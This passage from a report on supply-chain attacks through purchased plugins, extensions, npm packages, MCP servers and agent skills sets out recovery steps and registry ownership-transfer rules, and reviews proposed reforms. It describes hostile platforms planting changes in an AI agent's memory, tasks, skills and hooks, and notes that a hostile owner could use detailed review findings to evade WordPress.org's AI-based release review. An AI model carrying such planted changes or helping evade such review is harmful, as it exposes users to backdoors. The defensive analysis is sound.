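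A backup made before the damage began can still contain the hostile code. A copy of an infected site from March 2026 would have had a clean configuration file but also the dormant backdoor, so restoring it would have brought the backdoor back. To choose a safe backup, the principal has to find out when the hostile code arrived.

A platform can leave changes in an agent's memory, its list of periodic tasks, its skills and hooks, and any code the agent wrote. It might also have used a stolen key to create another key, which will keep working after the principal cancels the first. A sensible order is to disconnect the platform, save the logs, cancel the old credentials and any made with them, and only then repair the files. The principal should create new credentials on a machine the platform never controlled. The principal should also recheck important decisions that relied on the platform's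 results, because removing malware won't correct a payment made on false information.

### What the registries require

Principals can do none of this for a sale they don't know about, and the main registries rarely tell them.

WordPress.org's *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner* lets the owner of a plugin with fewer than 10,000 users transfer it by choosing the buyer from a menu. Owners of larger or featured plugins must email the plugins team with a reason and the buyer's user name. According to mySites.guru, the team confirms that the owner authorised the transfer but doesn't vet the buyer or notify users. The rules are stricter for someone adopting an abandoned plugin. *Take Over an Existing Plugin* requires them to record the new ownership in the plugin's readme file and, if they can't reach the original developer, to submit their code for review.

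WordPress.org's main protection now applies to plugin releases rather than their owners. Since 5 June 2026, it has held every release before distributing it through the official update system, at first for up to 24 hours and now for six, while several AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes. Perez (2026), in *Automated security review for plugin releases*, reports that the system flagged a backdoor on 28 July in a plugin with about 20,000 installations, and that no copies went out through the update system. At the time, a high score from the review didn't automatically block a release. The team closed the plugin 26 minutes after an alert from Wordfence, and has since made blocking automatic.

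This would have given WordPress.org a good chance of catching Essential Plugin's first hostile release. However, *Automated Security Review* explains that everyone with the right to change a blocked plugin is emailed the findings, down to the file and line. An honest developer needs these details to fix a mistake, but a hostile owner could use them to revise the code until it passes.

Chrome Web Store support staff handle transfers between developers. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists new developers and significant code changes among the reasons for closer review, but not a change of owner. When CB (2024), in *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions*, asked how a transfer affects an extension's standing, Patrick Kettner replied that the extension keeps its identifier and creation date, and that a transfer doesn't affect a "Featured" badge. A sale may not need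 a formal transfer, because the account that owns an extension can add new administrators, as Google's *Share ownership* describes, so a seller could add the buyer and then leave.

Since August 2026, developers have also had to tell users about any changes they make after installation to how they handle data (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). An honest buyer who wants to collect more data now has to disclose it, but someone planning theft will presumably ignore the rule. Once Google finds malware, it can disable the extension on every user's device.

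To transfer a package on npm, the JavaScript package registry, the owner invites the buyer as a maintainer and then leaves. The steps in npm's *Transferring a package from a user account to another user account* include no review or notice to users. Packages whose names contain the owner's account name can't be transferred, so a buyer would need to take over the account or publish under a new name. npm once told a maintainer that offering the package koa-router for sale broke its terms, but the package still went to a new maintainer.

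Several newer npm protections target stolen accounts. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) describes a 72-hour publishing ban after an important account changes its email address, with an alert to the old address. If the owner sold the account, the alert would go to the seller, who already knows about the change. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) lets a maintainer approve each release before publication, but after a sale that maintainer is the buyer. The automated scan described in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) is more relevant because it covers every new package version, whoever publishes it.

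The official registry of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain. Whoever proves control of that account or domain can publish under the name, so someone who buys the account or domain also gets the publishing rights. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and has no rule on changes of owner.

| Registry | What a transfer requires | Notice of the sale to users | Check on new releases |
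|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress.org | A menu choice for small plugins; an emailed request for large or featured ones | None | Six-hour wait and automated review |
| Chrome Web Store | A support request, or none if the buyer joins the seller's account | None | Review of every submission |
| npm | An invitation that the buyer accepts | None in the transfer procedure | Automated scan, usually about five minutes |
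| Official MCP Registry | Control of the linked account or domain | None in the moderation policy | Left to package registries and marketplaces |
| ClawHub (skills) | Administrator access to both the old and new owner's accounts | None in the publishing guide | Automated checks before general release |

The ClawHub entries come from OpenClaw's *Publishing*. Many other skill registries are just lists of GitHub repositories, and *Skills registry threat models* finds that they mostly don't notify users when a skill's maintainers change. Updates usually install without new approval, even when the new version requests more access.

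### Proposals for change

The simplest proposal is to tell users when a plugin changes owner. A WP Tavern writer who sold a plugin called Members in 2019 announced the sale on a blog, social media and the support forums, but some users were only just finding out a year later. A notice from the registry would help, since even an honest seller who tries this hard can't reach everyone.

Mika Epstein of the WordPress plugins team supported the idea but expected to catch "MAYBE half of the changes", because a buyer sometimes acquires a whole company, including its WordPress.org account. One reader objected that if only some sales were announced, users might assume that no notice meant no change of owner. That risk is real, but telling nobody seems worse, and the registry could state that it can't detect every sale.

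Another reader wanted WordPress to hold back updates until the user acknowledged the new owner. Someone who repairs WordPress sites replied that missing updates caused 75% of the problems they saw, and that holding back updates would cause more. A notice that stays on the screen until the user dismisses it would not delay updates, though many people would dismiss it unread.

Waiting periods give scanners and researchers time to examine a release. Tran argues that a delay of 48 to 72 hours would have contained an attack through Cyberhaven's browser extension, which took about 25 hours to detect. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reports that npm users can set their own delay. However, if an attack is discovered only because it reached someone, a delay that everyone adopts just postpones the discovery. A buyer can also outlast any practical delay,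 as Essential Plugin's buyer did, so someone has to examine the code during the wait.

mySites.guru proposes a mandatory review of the new owner's first release, together with a notice to users. This would have caught Essential Plugin, but a patient buyer could publish a few harmless releases first, and a buyer who hid the sale would avoid the review. WordPress.org's practice of checking every release deals with both problems, at the price of some false alarms and a few hours' delay for urgent fixes. It can't be copied for remote tool servers, whose owners don't have to publish releases.
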